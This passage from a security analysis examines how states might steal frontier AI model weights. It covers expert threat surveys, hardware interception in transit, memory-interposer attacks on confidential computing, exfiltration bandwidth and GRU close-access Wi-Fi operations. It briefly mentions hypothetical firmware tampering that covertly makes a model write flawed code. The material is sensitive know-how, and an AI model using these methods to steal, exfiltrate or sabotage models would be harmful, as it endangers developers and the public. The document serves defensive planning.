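Some of it may also come from a change in method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts whether each attack was feasible, yes or no, and converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. The scores therefore mainly reflect how many experts considered an attack feasible. If every expert thought an attack had a 55% chance of success and so answered yes, it could receive the highest score, although 55% would be a 3 on the 2024 scale. This means the scores in the two reports aren't comparable, even though both run from 1 to 5.

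The panel was also small for the range of subjects it covered. Three participants had expertise in human intelligence attacks, three in hardware security, one in supply chain attacks and one in radio-based attacks. Most of those who put human intelligence first therefore specialized in something else. Their judgment is weak evidence of how a foreign intelligence service would recruit an AI company's employees, though they may still be right, and security staff at these companies may know very well how freely their colleagues talk.

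### Where the experts disagree

The experts in the 2024 study disagreed most about methods outside ordinary hacking, and about attackers at OC4 and OC5. The case for planning from capabilities depends heavily on the scores for OC4 and OC5 attackers using those methods. A score of 3 for a state attack might mean that all the experts thought the chance was about even, or that half thought the attack easy and half thought it nearly impossible.

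RAND did not calculate exact averages either. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. It then looked for what it calls a "center of mass" of their opinions. It disregarded claims that known cases contradicted, such as a claim that a type of attacker couldn't use a method that several such attackers had already used. This was sensible, but it tends to push scores upwards, because a single known success can refute a claim that an attack is infeasible, while a lack of known successes can't refute a claim that it is easy.

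The experts disagreed even more about what would stop a state. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others said no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A developer could cite either view to justify going no further than SL3.

In the later study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that some experts from traditional cyber security doubted that physical security measures such as soundproofing and shielded facilities were necessary or worth the money. Most experts from the intelligence community considered these measures essential for defending against states.

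Intelligence staff may recommend these measures because they have seen operations that their colleagues in industry have never heard of, or because they spent their careers in shielded buildings and are used to such measures. Both explanations are probably partly true, but outsiders can't tell how much weight to give each while the evidence stays classified. A government that wanted companies to take these measures could show some of that evidence to a few of the companies' security staff.

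The experts disagreed much less about insiders. In 2024 they generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk and deserved a lot of effort. In the later study they overwhelmingly agreed that insiders and human intelligence were among the main threats to research ideas. The case for protecting weights against a company's own staff is therefore considerably stronger than the case for shielding its walls, although RAND's framework recommends both.

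### Help from governments

In 2024 RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5. It did not think off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Some of the equipment a developer would need did not exist, including secure hardware designed specifically for running AI models. RAND thought reaching SL5 would probably require help from the national security community.

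Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend this to the top two levels to find research ideas. Companies might not be able to achieve some of the measures at those levels without government involvement. A company can pay for an isolated building, but it may need a government to accredit the site or give its staff security clearances.

All of this can take years, so developers have a reason to begin before they have much evidence of attacks. If a secure facility takes three years to build, a company that waits for a recorded theft before starting will spend the next three years without the facility, and the stolen weights may be its own. Such attacks don't have to be common to justify starting early, as long as there is a reasonable chance that the company will want the facility within a few years.

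The argument supports early planning more strongly than early construction. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may eventually need the top security levels to identify the slowest items and plan for them now, even if completion is years away. In the earlier report, RAND generally recommends that a company finish one security level before investing in the next, partly because costs rise steeply. However, it recommends that companies that have to climb several levels within a few years start on the slowest measures in parallel.

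Working with a government is less attractive where that government might itself want the weights. Most of RAND's analysis assumes a foreign state that has to act in secret, but RAND also says that companies will find it significantly harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of cyber or physical operations at home.

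## Interception and alteration of hardware in transit

The best evidence on whether hardware interdiction works comes from individual operations, only a few of which are public. The public cases show that it has worked against telephone networks and embassies, but getting model weights out of an AI data centre is a different and probably harder job.

### The NSA's account

The fullest account an attacker has given of intercepting hardware in transit is the NSA's *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), a short article that a manager wrote for colleagues. (SIGINT, or signals intelligence, is the interception of communications.) The agency and its partners intercept servers, routers and other network devices being shipped to a target and redirect them to a secret location. There, staff from Tailored Access Operations, the NSA's hacking unit, install "beacon implants"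 in the devices, repack them and put them back in transit. Once a device is running, its beacon can contact the NSA, which uses the connection to explore the target's network.

In the manager's example, the NSA knew that the state-run Syrian Telecommunications Establishment was about to receive devices for its internet backbone, and it put beacons in them during shipping. After several months, one beacon connected back to the NSA. Operators then discovered that the country's mobile phone network, which they had never got into, ran over the same backbone. They could now automatically collect records of who called whom and from where. This gave them access to other mobile networks in the region.

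The manager called these operations some of the most productive in the unit because they place access points in hard-to-enter networks in advance. But the manager worked in that unit and was telling colleagues about a success. The article leaves out how many shipments the NSA altered, how many beacons never called back and how many the targets found. The manager could have told the same story about Syria even if only one shipment in fifty had produced anything useful.

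The manager also did not explain why the implant was silent for months. The device may have sat in a warehouse, or the implant may have been designed to wait. If it was designed to wait, a customer who watched the new device closely for its first two weeks would have seen nothing unusual.

The Intercept's *Everybody Does It*, a review of the files Snowden leaked, describes a second NSA interdiction. The target was building an internet phone network for classified calls and had ordered equipment from a manufacturer in China. According to a 2013 slide, the NSA intercepted the order at an "overseas location" and fitted the equipment with beacons. So a service with enough reach can do this outside its own country and without a domestic manufacturer's help, though probably at greater risk.

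Both operations became public through Snowden, and nothing public suggests that either target found the implants. The journalist Glenn Greenwald printed the 2010 article in a book in May 2014, almost four years after the manager wrote it. In January 2015, the German magazine *Der Spiegel* published a fuller version that named the Syrian target. The document was marked for declassification in 2035.

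Photographs with the article appeared to show NSA staff opening a Cisco box. Cisco's *Customer Recommendations*, first issued three days after the book, denied that the company worked with any government to weaken its products. Cisco also pointed out that the document did not identify a specific Cisco product, an implant technique or a new vulnerability. Customers therefore had nothing definite to look for, and Cisco could only advise them to harden their networks and compare the traffic leaving each part of the network with what they expected.

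Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, complained to President Obama. Schneier (2015) reported in *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* that by March 2015 Cisco was offering to ship equipment to fake addresses. This may help against an agency that picks out parcels by their labels, unless the agency can also read the order.

### Sixteen typewriters

The Soviet typewriter bugs are the best-documented case from the victim's side. The Defense Science Board used them to show how hard planted weaknesses are to find. The details come from *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), the NSA's history of the case.

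US diplomats in Moscow used IBM Selectric typewriters, which print with a rotating ball. Small metal arms turn the ball to the right letter, and each letter needs a different combination of movements. The Soviet bug, hidden inside a metal bar that looked solid, sensed these movements magnetically. It stored up to eight characters as four bits each and sent them to a nearby listening post in a very short radio burst. The bursts used the same frequency band as Soviet television stations, which helped hide them. The Soviets could switch the bug off remotely when inspectors were in the building.

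The first bugged machine arrived in Moscow in October 1976. Two years later, US inspectors came close to discovering the operation. They found an antenna in the embassy chimney but never worked out what it was for. A technician also checked typewriters, but x-rayed only the motor and parts of the power supply, assuming that a bug would draw power there, when the bugs of that period ran on batteries.

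In August 1983 the NSA learned that an ally had found a sophisticated Soviet bug in its embassy. Maneki doesn't name the ally, but Crypto Museum identifies it as France, which had found the device in a teleprinter in Moscow that January. The NSA reasoned that the Soviets had surely done something similar to the United States. In February 1984 President Reagan approved a plan, called GUNMAN, to replace the electronic equipment in the US embassy in Moscow and examine the old machines back in the US.

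The NSA flew in about ten tons of equipment and took eleven tons out, telling most embassy staff that they were getting an upgrade. About 25 people then searched the old equipment by comparing x-rays of each item with x-rays of clean ones. Many expected to find the bug in a cipher machine. On the evening of 23 July 1984, a technician working alone noticed an extra coil on a typewriter's power switch, x-rayed the whole machine and found the bug. The technician later attributed the discovery to luck.

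Further searches brought the total to sixteen bugged typewriters, thirteen in the Moscow embassy and three in the Leningrad consulate. Four of them had reached Moscow in January 1984, five months after the NSA heard about the French bug. Soviet intelligence most likely installed the bugs while Soviet customs held the typewriters. NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician could install one in half an hour.

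The operation went undiscovered for almost eight years. CBS News made it public in March 1985, eight months after its discovery. The United States never found out how much information it had lost. The FBI tried to establish who had used each typewriter, but the State Department routinely destroyed the relevant records every two years.

GUNMAN is good evidence that routine inspection can miss a well-made implant, even when the victim knows that a hostile service is operating around it. It also shows that a search can succeed, given a specific warning, clean machines for comparison and a lot of labour. A server is much harder to search than a typewriter. The hardware security researcher Joe FitzPatrick told The Intercept that a modern server has hundreds of active components, and dozens that run their own firmware. Proving a server clean would require destructive testing against a known good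 reference machine, which FitzPatrick thought would be difficult or impossible to define.

### The Supermicro dispute

The most famous alleged case may not have happened. In October 2018, *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese military operatives had added tiny chips to server motherboards made for Supermicro, a Californian company, and that the altered servers had reached about 30 US companies, including Apple and Amazon. The magazine cited 17 anonymous sources, including six current and former senior national security officials.

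Apple, Amazon and Supermicro flatly denied Bloomberg's story. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's NCSC said they had no reason to doubt the companies, and two of the experts quoted by name in the story said publicly that they were sceptical of it. Bloomberg stood by its reporting.

In February 2021 the same reporters returned with a longer history. Robertson and Riley (2021), in *The Long Hack*, described three incidents:

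- In 2010, the Defense Department found thousands of its servers sending military network data to China, because of code hidden in chips that handle start-up.
- In 2014, Intel discovered that a Chinese group had got into its network through a server that downloaded malware from a supplier's update site.
- In 2015, the FBI warned several companies about an extra chip on a manufacturer's boards.

According to 14 former law enforcement and intelligence officials, the FBI began a counterintelligence investigation around 2012 and monitored a small group of Supermicro workers. Supermicro (2021) called the story "a mishmash of disparate and inaccurate allegations" and quoted the NSA as saying it could not confirm that the incident had ever occurred. Schneier (2021), in *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems*, treated the new report as a major story about real hacking, while Hackett (2021),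 in *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions*, was unconvinced.

None of the three incidents would be an interdiction even if every claim were true. The Intel intrusion came through a software download, and the extra chip was supposedly added at the factory.

The biggest problem with the chip story is that nobody has publicly produced one of the chips in the eight years since the first report. That wouldn't mean much if the claim were about a single router in Syria, but an operation that reached 30 companies should have left many altered boards with many engineers who could have shown one to a reporter. The FBI might have collected the boards and kept them secret, as the NSA tried to do with the typewriters, but so many people knew about the typewriters that the story came out within a year. The chip claim deserves little weight as evidence of what China has done.

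Whether the Bloomberg story was true is a separate question from whether China could carry out such an attack. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher who strongly dismissed the story, told The Intercept that an attack like the one it described would have worked.

### Becoming the supplier

An intelligence service can sell the goods itself instead of intercepting a shipment. On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded almost simultaneously, and hand-held radios exploded the next day. The blasts killed dozens of people, including children, and injured thousands. The pagers carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company, which said that BAC Consulting, a Budapest firm, had made them under licence. Press investigations identified BAC as an Israeli front. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged in November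 that he had approved the operation.

The operation came to light because Israel set off the explosives. If Israel had used the altered devices only to listen, Hezbollah might still be using them. Two retired Mossad officers later told the CBS programme 60 Minutes that the operation had begun with the radios about ten years earlier. Hezbollah had turned to pagers because it feared that Israel could track its phones, so a security precaution helped get the altered pagers to its members.

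Other services have used the same approach for espionage, most famously through Crypto AG, the Swiss cipher machine maker that the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned. The files that The Intercept reviewed describe two smaller cases. By 2005, Germany's foreign intelligence service had set up several front companies to get access to computer components. France's service supplied computers and fax machines to Senegal's security services from 2002, and within two years could reportedly read everything the machines processed. The claim about France rests on one source with indirect access, and the public learned of it only through Snowden's files, more than a decade after the deliveries.

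A frontier developer buys most of its servers from a few large manufacturers, which an intelligence service could not easily impersonate. The developer is probably more exposed when it buys from small firms it hardly knows, for example when it needs spare parts or cables in a hurry.

### Trackers in AI servers

The closest known parallel to an attack on AI hardware comes from US law enforcement. In August 2025, Reuters' *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips to catch smugglers who break US export controls. In one 2024 case, a shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers themselves.

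The news came from anonymous sources about a year after that shipment, but some smugglers already knew. Two resellers in China told Reuters that they regularly searched diverted servers for trackers, and another person had seen videos of resellers removing them. Unlike these resellers, ordinary buyers seldom expect to find a hidden device or take their machines apart to look for one.

A tracker is much simpler than an implant. It needs a battery and a radio, but it doesn't have to connect to the computer around it or survive a software update. US agents also have legal powers over US exports that a foreign service lacks. Still, the case shows that somebody can open an AI server in transit, put a device inside and send the server on to the buyer, perhaps without the manufacturer's knowledge. Dell said it was not aware of any such government initiative.

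Many other outsiders, from thieves to customs officers, got hold of AI hardware in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* relayed an NBC report that thieves had taken more than $100 million of computing and related equipment since June. A single theft in Reno, Nevada, was worth $38 million. Rogelberg (2026), in *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand*, described a theft that yielded no hardware. Evertiq's *Malaysia seizes AI servers in suspected chip smuggling network* (2026) reported that Malaysian customs seized servers worth about $12.1 million at Kuala Lumpur airport in October.

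These were thefts and seizures, with no sign of secret alteration. Owners notice a theft as soon as the shipment fails to arrive, whereas an intelligence service that alters hardware has to deliver it looking untouched and roughly on time. But the thieves' methods included faking GPS signals, which could also hide a detour from a buyer who tracks its shipments. And if a customs service can hold AI servers at an airport, an intelligence service that works with it can probably open them.

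### What an implant could see

A developer can keep its weights encrypted in storage and while they cross a network, but servers have to decrypt them to run the model. The decrypted weights are then in the memory of the AI chips. An implant is useful for theft if it can read that memory, obtain the decryption key, or give an outsider control of a machine that can do either.

Network cards are an attractive place for an implant. An internal wiki of the US intelligence agencies, which The Intercept quotes, describes them as well placed to plant malware and send information out. A card that only intercepts traffic will capture the weights in encrypted form if the developer has encrypted them properly. But many cards can also read and write the server's main memory directly, unless the server restricts them, and some of the data that passes through that memory may be unencrypted.

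Another good target is the baseboard management controller, a miniature computer that lets administrators restart or repair a server remotely. Bloomberg's sources claimed that the Supermicro chips were connected to it. FitzPatrick and others doubted the story, but experts agreed that a backdoor in the controller would be a good way to take over a server. An attacker who controls it may be able to change the software that loads when the machine starts. Malicious firmware at this level can survive erasing the drives and reinstalling the operating system.

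So an implant in the right server could plausibly get at the weights, but the attacker's first difficulty is choosing that server. A large developer uses many thousands of similar machines, and an attacker who alters a few in transit may not know which will run the newest model. A large model may also be spread over several servers, each holding only part of it. In Syria, the NSA knew exactly where the equipment was going but still did not foresee how much it could reach from there.

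### Getting terabytes out

Suppose the weights come to two terabytes. A fast data-centre network card could send that much in about a minute, but the attacker would need to do it unnoticed. If the attacker sent only one gigabyte a day to avoid attention, the transfer would take about five and a half years, and the model would be badly out of date by then. At 100 gigabytes a day it would take 20 days, but there is no good reason for a server deep inside a data centre to send so much to an unknown address. The developer could catch this with the monitoring that Cisco recommended in 2014, even without knowing that the server contained an implant.

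An attacker could compress the file to perhaps a quarter of its size by storing each number less precisely, and models often still work well after this. At one gigabyte a day, sending it out would still take well over a year. The attacker would do better using a server that answers the public, because it already sends out a lot of data and a little more is easier to hide.

The known successes involved much less data than a set of model weights. The typewriter bugs sent text a few letters at a time. The Syrian implant sat on an internet backbone, where heavy outside traffic is normal, and call records are small. Neither case is strong evidence on whether an implant could send a very large file out of a network built to prevent it.

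If the network has no outside connection, the implant needs a radio or a person to pass data in or out. The Intercept found a 2007 list of NSA project ideas that included attaching a short-range radio to a hard drive. Such a radio might carry commands and passwords, but sending terabytes of model weights would take a long time, and somebody would have to be near enough to receive them. An employee with a storage device could carry all the weights out in one trip.

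An implant may therefore be most useful for stealing something small, such as an encryption key. A typical key is 256 bits long, which even the typewriter bug could have sent in eight bursts. The key makes an encrypted copy of the weights worth stealing, though a hacker or an employee still has to get that copy out. The NSA's manager similarly described interdiction as a way to place access points for later use. A developer that stops large transfers out of its network has dealt with a good part of the danger from implants, but it also has to protect the places where encrypted copies are kept.

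Interdiction probably suits sabotage better than theft, because an attacker can corrupt a model while sending very little data in either direction. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reported on a study in which the security firm Eclypsium argued that tampered firmware or management processors could subtly change a model while it runs, for instance by making it write code with a particular security flaw. Eclypsium was describing a hypothetical attack.

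### Attacks on confidential computing

Confidential computing partly protects against these attacks. The processor encrypts what it keeps in memory, so even the machine's operator can't read it. It can also sign an attestation, a statement that it is genuine and is running the expected software. A developer can withhold the key to its weights until a server supplies a valid attestation.

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three ways to break this protection on Intel and AMD processors. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

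| Attack | Researchers | Cost of equipment | Memory affected | What the interposer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and University of Birmingham | Under €50 | DDR4, an older type | Alters signals to open protected areas |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | About $1,000 at most | DDR4 | Watches encrypted data |
| TEE.fail | Largely the WireTap team | Under $1,000 | DDR5, in newer servers | Watches encrypted data |

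The attacks exploit a shortcut in the encryption, which produces the same output whenever the processor writes the same data to the same place. An observer who can match known data with its encrypted form can gradually build a dictionary of these pairs and use it to work out secrets.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the cost of equipment for this kind of attack at around $170,000. They did it with second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. They also extracted the key that Intel processors use to sign attestations, which let them pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. Workloads they ran on unprotected graphics processors also passed Nvidia's version of attestation.

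If a developer sends its weights to any server with a valid attestation, an attacker with a forged one might receive them as a normal delivery, which would avoid the problem of moving terabytes unnoticed. The risk is greatest when a developer runs its models on hardware that others own. It is much lower if the developer also checks the machine's identity and location. Chuang and colleagues report that several cryptocurrency projects are adding such checks.

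The manufacturers do not plan to fix this on current chips. Intel (2025) considers physical attacks of this type out of scope for its protections, as does AMD in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). A real fix needs changes to the processor itself. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on ways to limit the damage, notes that somebody has to install the interposer on the machine, so a well-guarded data centre is considerably safer.

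Guards at the data centre can't stop an interposer that is already inside the server when it arrives. SecurityWeek reported that the Battering RAM team named tampering with memory modules during manufacture or shipping as one realistic route. KU Leuven also mentioned government surveillance of the kind Snowden revealed, and said the attack leaves no trace.

However, no one has publicly shown an implant of this kind that could travel unnoticed inside a current AI server. Battering RAM's small board would be fairly easy to hide, but it works only with the older memory. TEE.fail works with the newer memory, but the researchers connected their interposer to a logic analyser, a laboratory instrument, and also needed control of the operating system, as Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. Both attacks read the processor's main memory, whereas the weights of a running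 model are mostly in the AI chips' own memory. A capable state could probably overcome some of these limits, since university teams got this far on very small budgets.

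## Wi-Fi attacks and physical intrusion at close range

Interdiction can put a device inside a target's building without anyone from the intelligence service going near it. A close-access operation is riskier because somebody usually has to carry equipment within range of the target, so a state that can hack from home needs a reason to attempt one. The fullest public evidence about those reasons comes from a GRU team that the Dutch caught in 2018.

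### Four officers in The Hague

In April 2018 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, was dealing with the use of chemical weapons in Syria and the poisoning in England of Sergei Skripal, a former GRU officer. Both matters were very important to Russia. An indictment filed in a US federal court in Pennsylvania, *United States of America v. Aleksei Sergeyevich Morenets* (2018), describes how the GRU responded.

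Four officers arrived in the Netherlands on 10 April with diplomatic passports, and an official from the Russian embassy took them through customs. They checked into a hotel next to the OPCW's headquarters, hired a car and hid hacking equipment in its boot. On 13 April they parked beside the OPCW with the boot facing the building and a jacket over the antenna. The equipment could intercept Wi-Fi signals from a distance and collect users' login details. An operator could control it from an attached laptop or over a mobile connection.

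The MIVD, the Dutch military intelligence service, stopped the officers that afternoon, after they had switched the equipment on. DutchNews' *Russian attempt to hack chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague thwarted* (2018) reports that they did not breach the OPCW's security. The officers were carrying €20,000 and $20,000 in cash, and tried to destroy their phones. One had kept a receipt for a taxi from GRU premises to the airport in Moscow.

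The Dutch defence ministry said that British intelligence had worked with it to disrupt the operation, according to Michigan Public's *U.S. Charges 7 Russian Intelligence Officers With Hacking*. Neither government explained how it had known about the team. *The GRU close access operation against the OPCW in perspective* (2018), a blog analysis, cites a Dutch newspaper's report that a Russian embassy employee involved in the attack kept calling Moscow. Somebody may have been listening to those calls, so the officers' mistake may have had nothing to do with Wi-Fi. A company without a friendly intelligence service watching the local embassy might never have learned about the car.

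The Dutch put the officers on a plane to Moscow the same day, though many accounts wrongly say they arrested them. According to the blog analysis, sending them home is the usual practice with spies under diplomatic cover, partly because each country wants its own officers back when they get caught. Another argument in the analysis is that the team's carelessness shows how little risk the GRU saw in working in the Netherlands.

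This weakens the argument that fear of arrest keeps officers at home. The GRU lost its equipment, and six months later the Dutch published the officers' names, photographs and methods, but none of the four went to prison.

### When the GRU sends people

According to the Pennsylvania indictment, the GRU often hacked its targets from Russia. It sent a team when remote hacking failed to capture login details, or when the captured accounts didn't have enough access. Once the team had broken in, it handed the access to colleagues in Russia.

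This supports the view that states usually send people only when remote intrusion doesn't work, but it also means that a company that makes remote intrusion harder gives a determined state more reason to send someone.

The indictment's dates suggest that the GRU didn't always wait for remote hacking to fail. In 2016 it was targeting the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) and its US counterpart, USADA, which had supported banning Russian athletes from the Rio Olympics over Russia's state doping programme. A GRU officer first travelled to Rio on 10 July. The first remote probing of WADA's network that the indictment mentions came on 18 July, and the first deceptive emails to its staff on 4 August. The indictment may leave out earlier attempts, but a simpler explanation is that the GRU wanted to be ready when anti-doping officials from many countries gathered in a few Rio hotels and used the Wi-Fi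 there.

The GRU then carried out remote and on-site work at the same time. While two officers were in Rio from 13 to 19 August, their colleagues made more than 24,000 attempts to break into the database of a USADA website. The GRU also used both methods against the OPCW. A later U.S. Department of Justice indictment alleged that the GRU sent the organisation deceptive emails in and around April 2018, the month of the visit.

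So a state may send people when remote hacking fails, and also when its targets are away from the office, because a hotel is much easier to attack than a headquarters.

### From a hotel to a head office

In Rio, the GRU captured an Olympic official's login to WADA's database and used it to access athletes' medical records. It also got into the mailbox of a senior USADA official who had been using hotel Wi-Fi. The mailbox held more than 90,000 messages and about 10 gigabytes of data. The GRU then tried the USADA official's login details on 33 other USADA systems and failed on all of them. The indictment doesn't explain why, but something in USADA's ordinary defences evidently blocked the attempts.

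In September 2016, a senior official at the Canadian Centre for Ethics in Sport attended a conference in Lausanne, Switzerland. One GRU officer booked into the official's hotel and another into one nearby. They compromised the hotel's Wi-Fi and got into the official's laptop. The next day, the official happened to look in the "Sent items" folder and found a badly spelled message to another sports body's chief medical officer, with the phone signature "Sent from my SamsunCopenhagen".

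The victim noticed this attack only by luck, and noticing it did not stop it. The GRU moved from the laptop into the centre's network in Canada and kept access until at least 24 October, when the centre took the network offline. The officers had booked their hotels for four nights, but the visit gave the GRU about five weeks of access to an organisation on another continent.

Equipment that the officers abandoned in The Hague 19 months later contained a record of the hotels' Wi-Fi networks, which was part of the evidence that they had been in Lausanne. It also placed one of them in Rio in August 2016 and at a hotel in Kuala Lumpur in December 2017. According to Michigan Public, Britain's ambassador to the Netherlands said the Malaysian operation had targeted the police and the attorney general's office because of the inquiry into the shooting down of Flight MH17. The officers also had train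 tickets to Switzerland, where they planned to target a laboratory that was analysing the poison used in the Skripal attack.

The public therefore knows of five trips by members of this team, and counterintelligence officers caught them in the act on one. We know about this team's history largely because it got caught, and trips by a team that never left its equipment behind would not be counted. We therefore can't infer that such trips have a 20% chance of discovery.

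In *GRU 26165*, an Atlantic Council article named after the officers' unit, Sherman (2022) notes that no similar operation by the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, has become public. He thinks on-site hacking abroad seems unique to this team among Russia's state hackers, but warns that the few known cases may not be representative. He describes the SVR as much more concerned with secrecy than the GRU, which could equally explain the lack of public cases.

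The United States also carries out close-access operations. The blog analysis of the OPCW case compares the equipment in the car with a Wi-Fi hacking system in the NSA documents that Snowden leaked. Joint CIA and NSA teams usually carry out such operations from inside US embassies. A team already working in an embassy near its target needs no flight, hotel or hired car, so it leaves fewer traces than the GRU officers did.

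### What a car outside an AI company could reach

The GRU's known successes all involved emails, medical records and passwords. A two-terabyte set of model weights is about 200 times the size of the USADA official's mailbox, but the radio link may not be the main difficulty. At 500 megabits per second, a speed good office Wi-Fi can reach, two terabytes would take about nine hours to transfer. A connection from a car park would probably be slower, but an attacker who could leave equipment in place for a few days might still get the weights.

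Reaching the weights from the Wi-Fi is the harder part. An attacker with an antenna in a car park is a serious threat if any researcher's laptop can download the weights. If the developer keeps them on machines that office laptops can't copy from, the attacker gets a way into the office network and perhaps some passwords, but still has to do most of the work of reaching the weights.

The Lausanne case is probably the closest parallel for a frontier developer, whose researchers go to conferences, stay in the same few hotels as their competitors and log in to work from their rooms. RAND's experts thought a leading state was somewhat more likely to succeed by targeting devices elsewhere than by directly accessing a company's sensitive systems. A developer can deal with much of this risk cheaply by giving travelling staff laptops that cannot be used to reach the weights.

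### The nearest neighbour

In February 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the security company Volexity noticed unusual activity on the network of a customer, a Washington, D.C., organisation with projects related to Ukraine. Volexity investigated for a month and a half, according to TechTarget's *Volexity details Russia's novel 'Nearest Neighbor Attack'*. It eventually attributed the break-in to the hacking group APT28, or Fancy Bear, the same GRU unit whose officers went to The Hague. Volexity published its account in November 2024 as *The Nearest Neighbor Attack* (Koessel, Adair and Lancaster, 2024).

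The hackers had guessed some employees' passwords. SC Media's *Neighboring Wi-Fi networks exploited in APT28 attack* explains that they couldn't log in over the internet with the passwords alone, because the organisation also required a second proof of identity. Its Wi-Fi required only the login details, but the hackers were thousands of miles out of range.

They solved this by hacking other organisations close to the target. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *APT28 Nearest Neighbor Campaign*, they looked there for computers with both wired and wireless connections. They could control such a computer through its wired connection and use its Wi-Fi to join the target's network next door. TechSpot reports that the chain ran through as many as three networks, and that the hackers kept trying to get back in after Volexity had found them.

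Volexity, quoted by SecurityWeek, wrote that this amounts to a close-access operation in which "the risk of being physically identified or detained has been removed". The attack still needed a device near the target, but it used a neighbour's device that was already there.

Physical distance therefore may not protect a company from the many attackers who are unwilling to travel. Any hacker who can break into a badly defended business on the same street may be able to get within radio range. A developer in a shared building depends partly on the security of the other tenants, over which it has little control.

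However, the attack was easier to stop than a visit from four officers with specialised equipment. It relied on guessed passwords, which were enough to log in to the Wi-Fi. Requiring a second proof of identity on the Wi-Fi as well would probably have blocked it. The organisation had protected its internet logins well but neglected the wireless ones, presumably because it thought no attacker was near enough to use them.

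The case is also hard to classify because the hackers worked from far away, as in any remote intrusion, but reached the target by radio, as in The Hague. An investigator who didn't trace the connection back through the neighbours could easily have concluded that someone had been sitting outside in a car.

### Hired helpers

Another way to avoid sending officers is to pay someone who is already in the country or willing to go. In September 2025, Dutch authorities arrested two 17-year-old boys on suspicion of spying. Infosecurity Magazine's *Dutch Authorities Arrest Teens in Foreign Interference Case* cites Dutch press reports that a pro-Russian hacker had contacted them on Telegram. One had reportedly carried a Wi-Fi sniffer, a device that maps wireless networks and can intercept data, past the offices of the European police agency Europol, its judicial counterpart Eurojust and the Canadian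 embassy in The Hague.

Dick Schoof, then the Dutch prime minister, called the case part of Russia's hybrid attacks on Europe. Prosecutors confirmed a link to "foreign interference" but would not confirm a link to Russia, and they didn't say who had noticed the boys or how. A judge kept one boy in detention and placed the other under house arrest.

Uren (2025), in *The Cyberespionage Gig Economy*, doubts that Dutch teenagers can replace skilled Russian hackers, but thinks they are cheaper, less risky and good enough for some tasks. A map of the Wi-Fi networks around a building would be very useful to a hacker in Russia planning to break in through a neighbour's network. Uren also suspects that Russian operations have been exposed twice in the Netherlands because its counterintelligence service is good, and expects that similar operations are happening in other countries.

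In a more ambitious case that reached a US court in November 2026, prosecutors charged Igor D'iu, a Russian national, with acting as an agent of Russia and stalking employees of a Silicon Valley company. The indictment doesn't name the company, but *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026) identifies it as Palantir, whose software Ukraine uses in the war. The charges are so far only allegations.

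According to court documents, D'iu's handlers recruited him through Telegram. He photographed the screens of employees' laptops outside two cafés near the company's offices in Palo Alto. He also carried a laptop and Wi-Fi equipment that the handlers could control remotely to collect data from any employees in range. These sessions lasted from a few minutes to three hours, and once he left the laptop somewhere in the middle of the night and collected it later. The handlers sent him profiles of employees, with home addresses, relatives and an assessment of each person's strengths and weaknesses. He checked addresses by knocking on doors and pretending to deliver food.

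Files like these would be useful to anyone who later wanted to recruit or threaten the people in them, so Wi-Fi collection may have been only part of the purpose.

The authorities found out because, in early September, he allegedly followed one of the company's employees for nearly 30 miles and ran a red light as she tried to get away. She called 911 and found a police patrol car. The company then gave the police security footage that showed his rented car outside its offices on earlier days. He told the police he had wanted to ask her on a date. His handlers ordered him to change cars and leave California. He came back several weeks later, and the authorities arrested him on 30 October, according to Inquisitr's *Federal grand jury indicts Igor D'iu on Russia agent and stalking charges* (2026).

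A frightened employee detected this operation, with help from the police and the company's cameras. Nothing in the published account suggests that anyone had noticed the Wi-Fi equipment, so D'iu might not have been caught if he had only sat in cafés with a laptop. The court filings don't say whether the equipment collected any employee data.

Martin reports that D'iu received three payments of $15,000, which together come to less than half a percent of the $10 million that RAND allows for an OC4 operation. The service also needs fewer skilled people on site. Operators could already control the equipment in The Hague over a mobile connection, so they mainly needed somebody nearby to carry it and park it. In 2018 the GRU used officers for that, and they flew home when the Dutch caught them. D'iu has no diplomatic passport and faces prison in the United States, while his handlers remain out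 of reach.

Hired helpers make close-access operations cheaper and less dangerous for the state behind them, which should make such operations more common. But these helpers also make mistakes that a trained officer probably wouldn't, so the known cases may be mostly the clumsy ones. If states are replacing trained officers with amateurs, the rise in reported cases could overstate how much these operations have grown.

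### The recorder at OpenAI

An outsider like D'iu could not easily get closer than a café, but an employee can walk into the building. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found an audio recorder in an executive conference room at its San Francisco offices. Somebody had covered it in toilet paper, hidden it behind a television and connected it to one of the set's USB ports. OpenAI reported the device to the FBI and said it had used its own AI models to work out what it was and where it had come from, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

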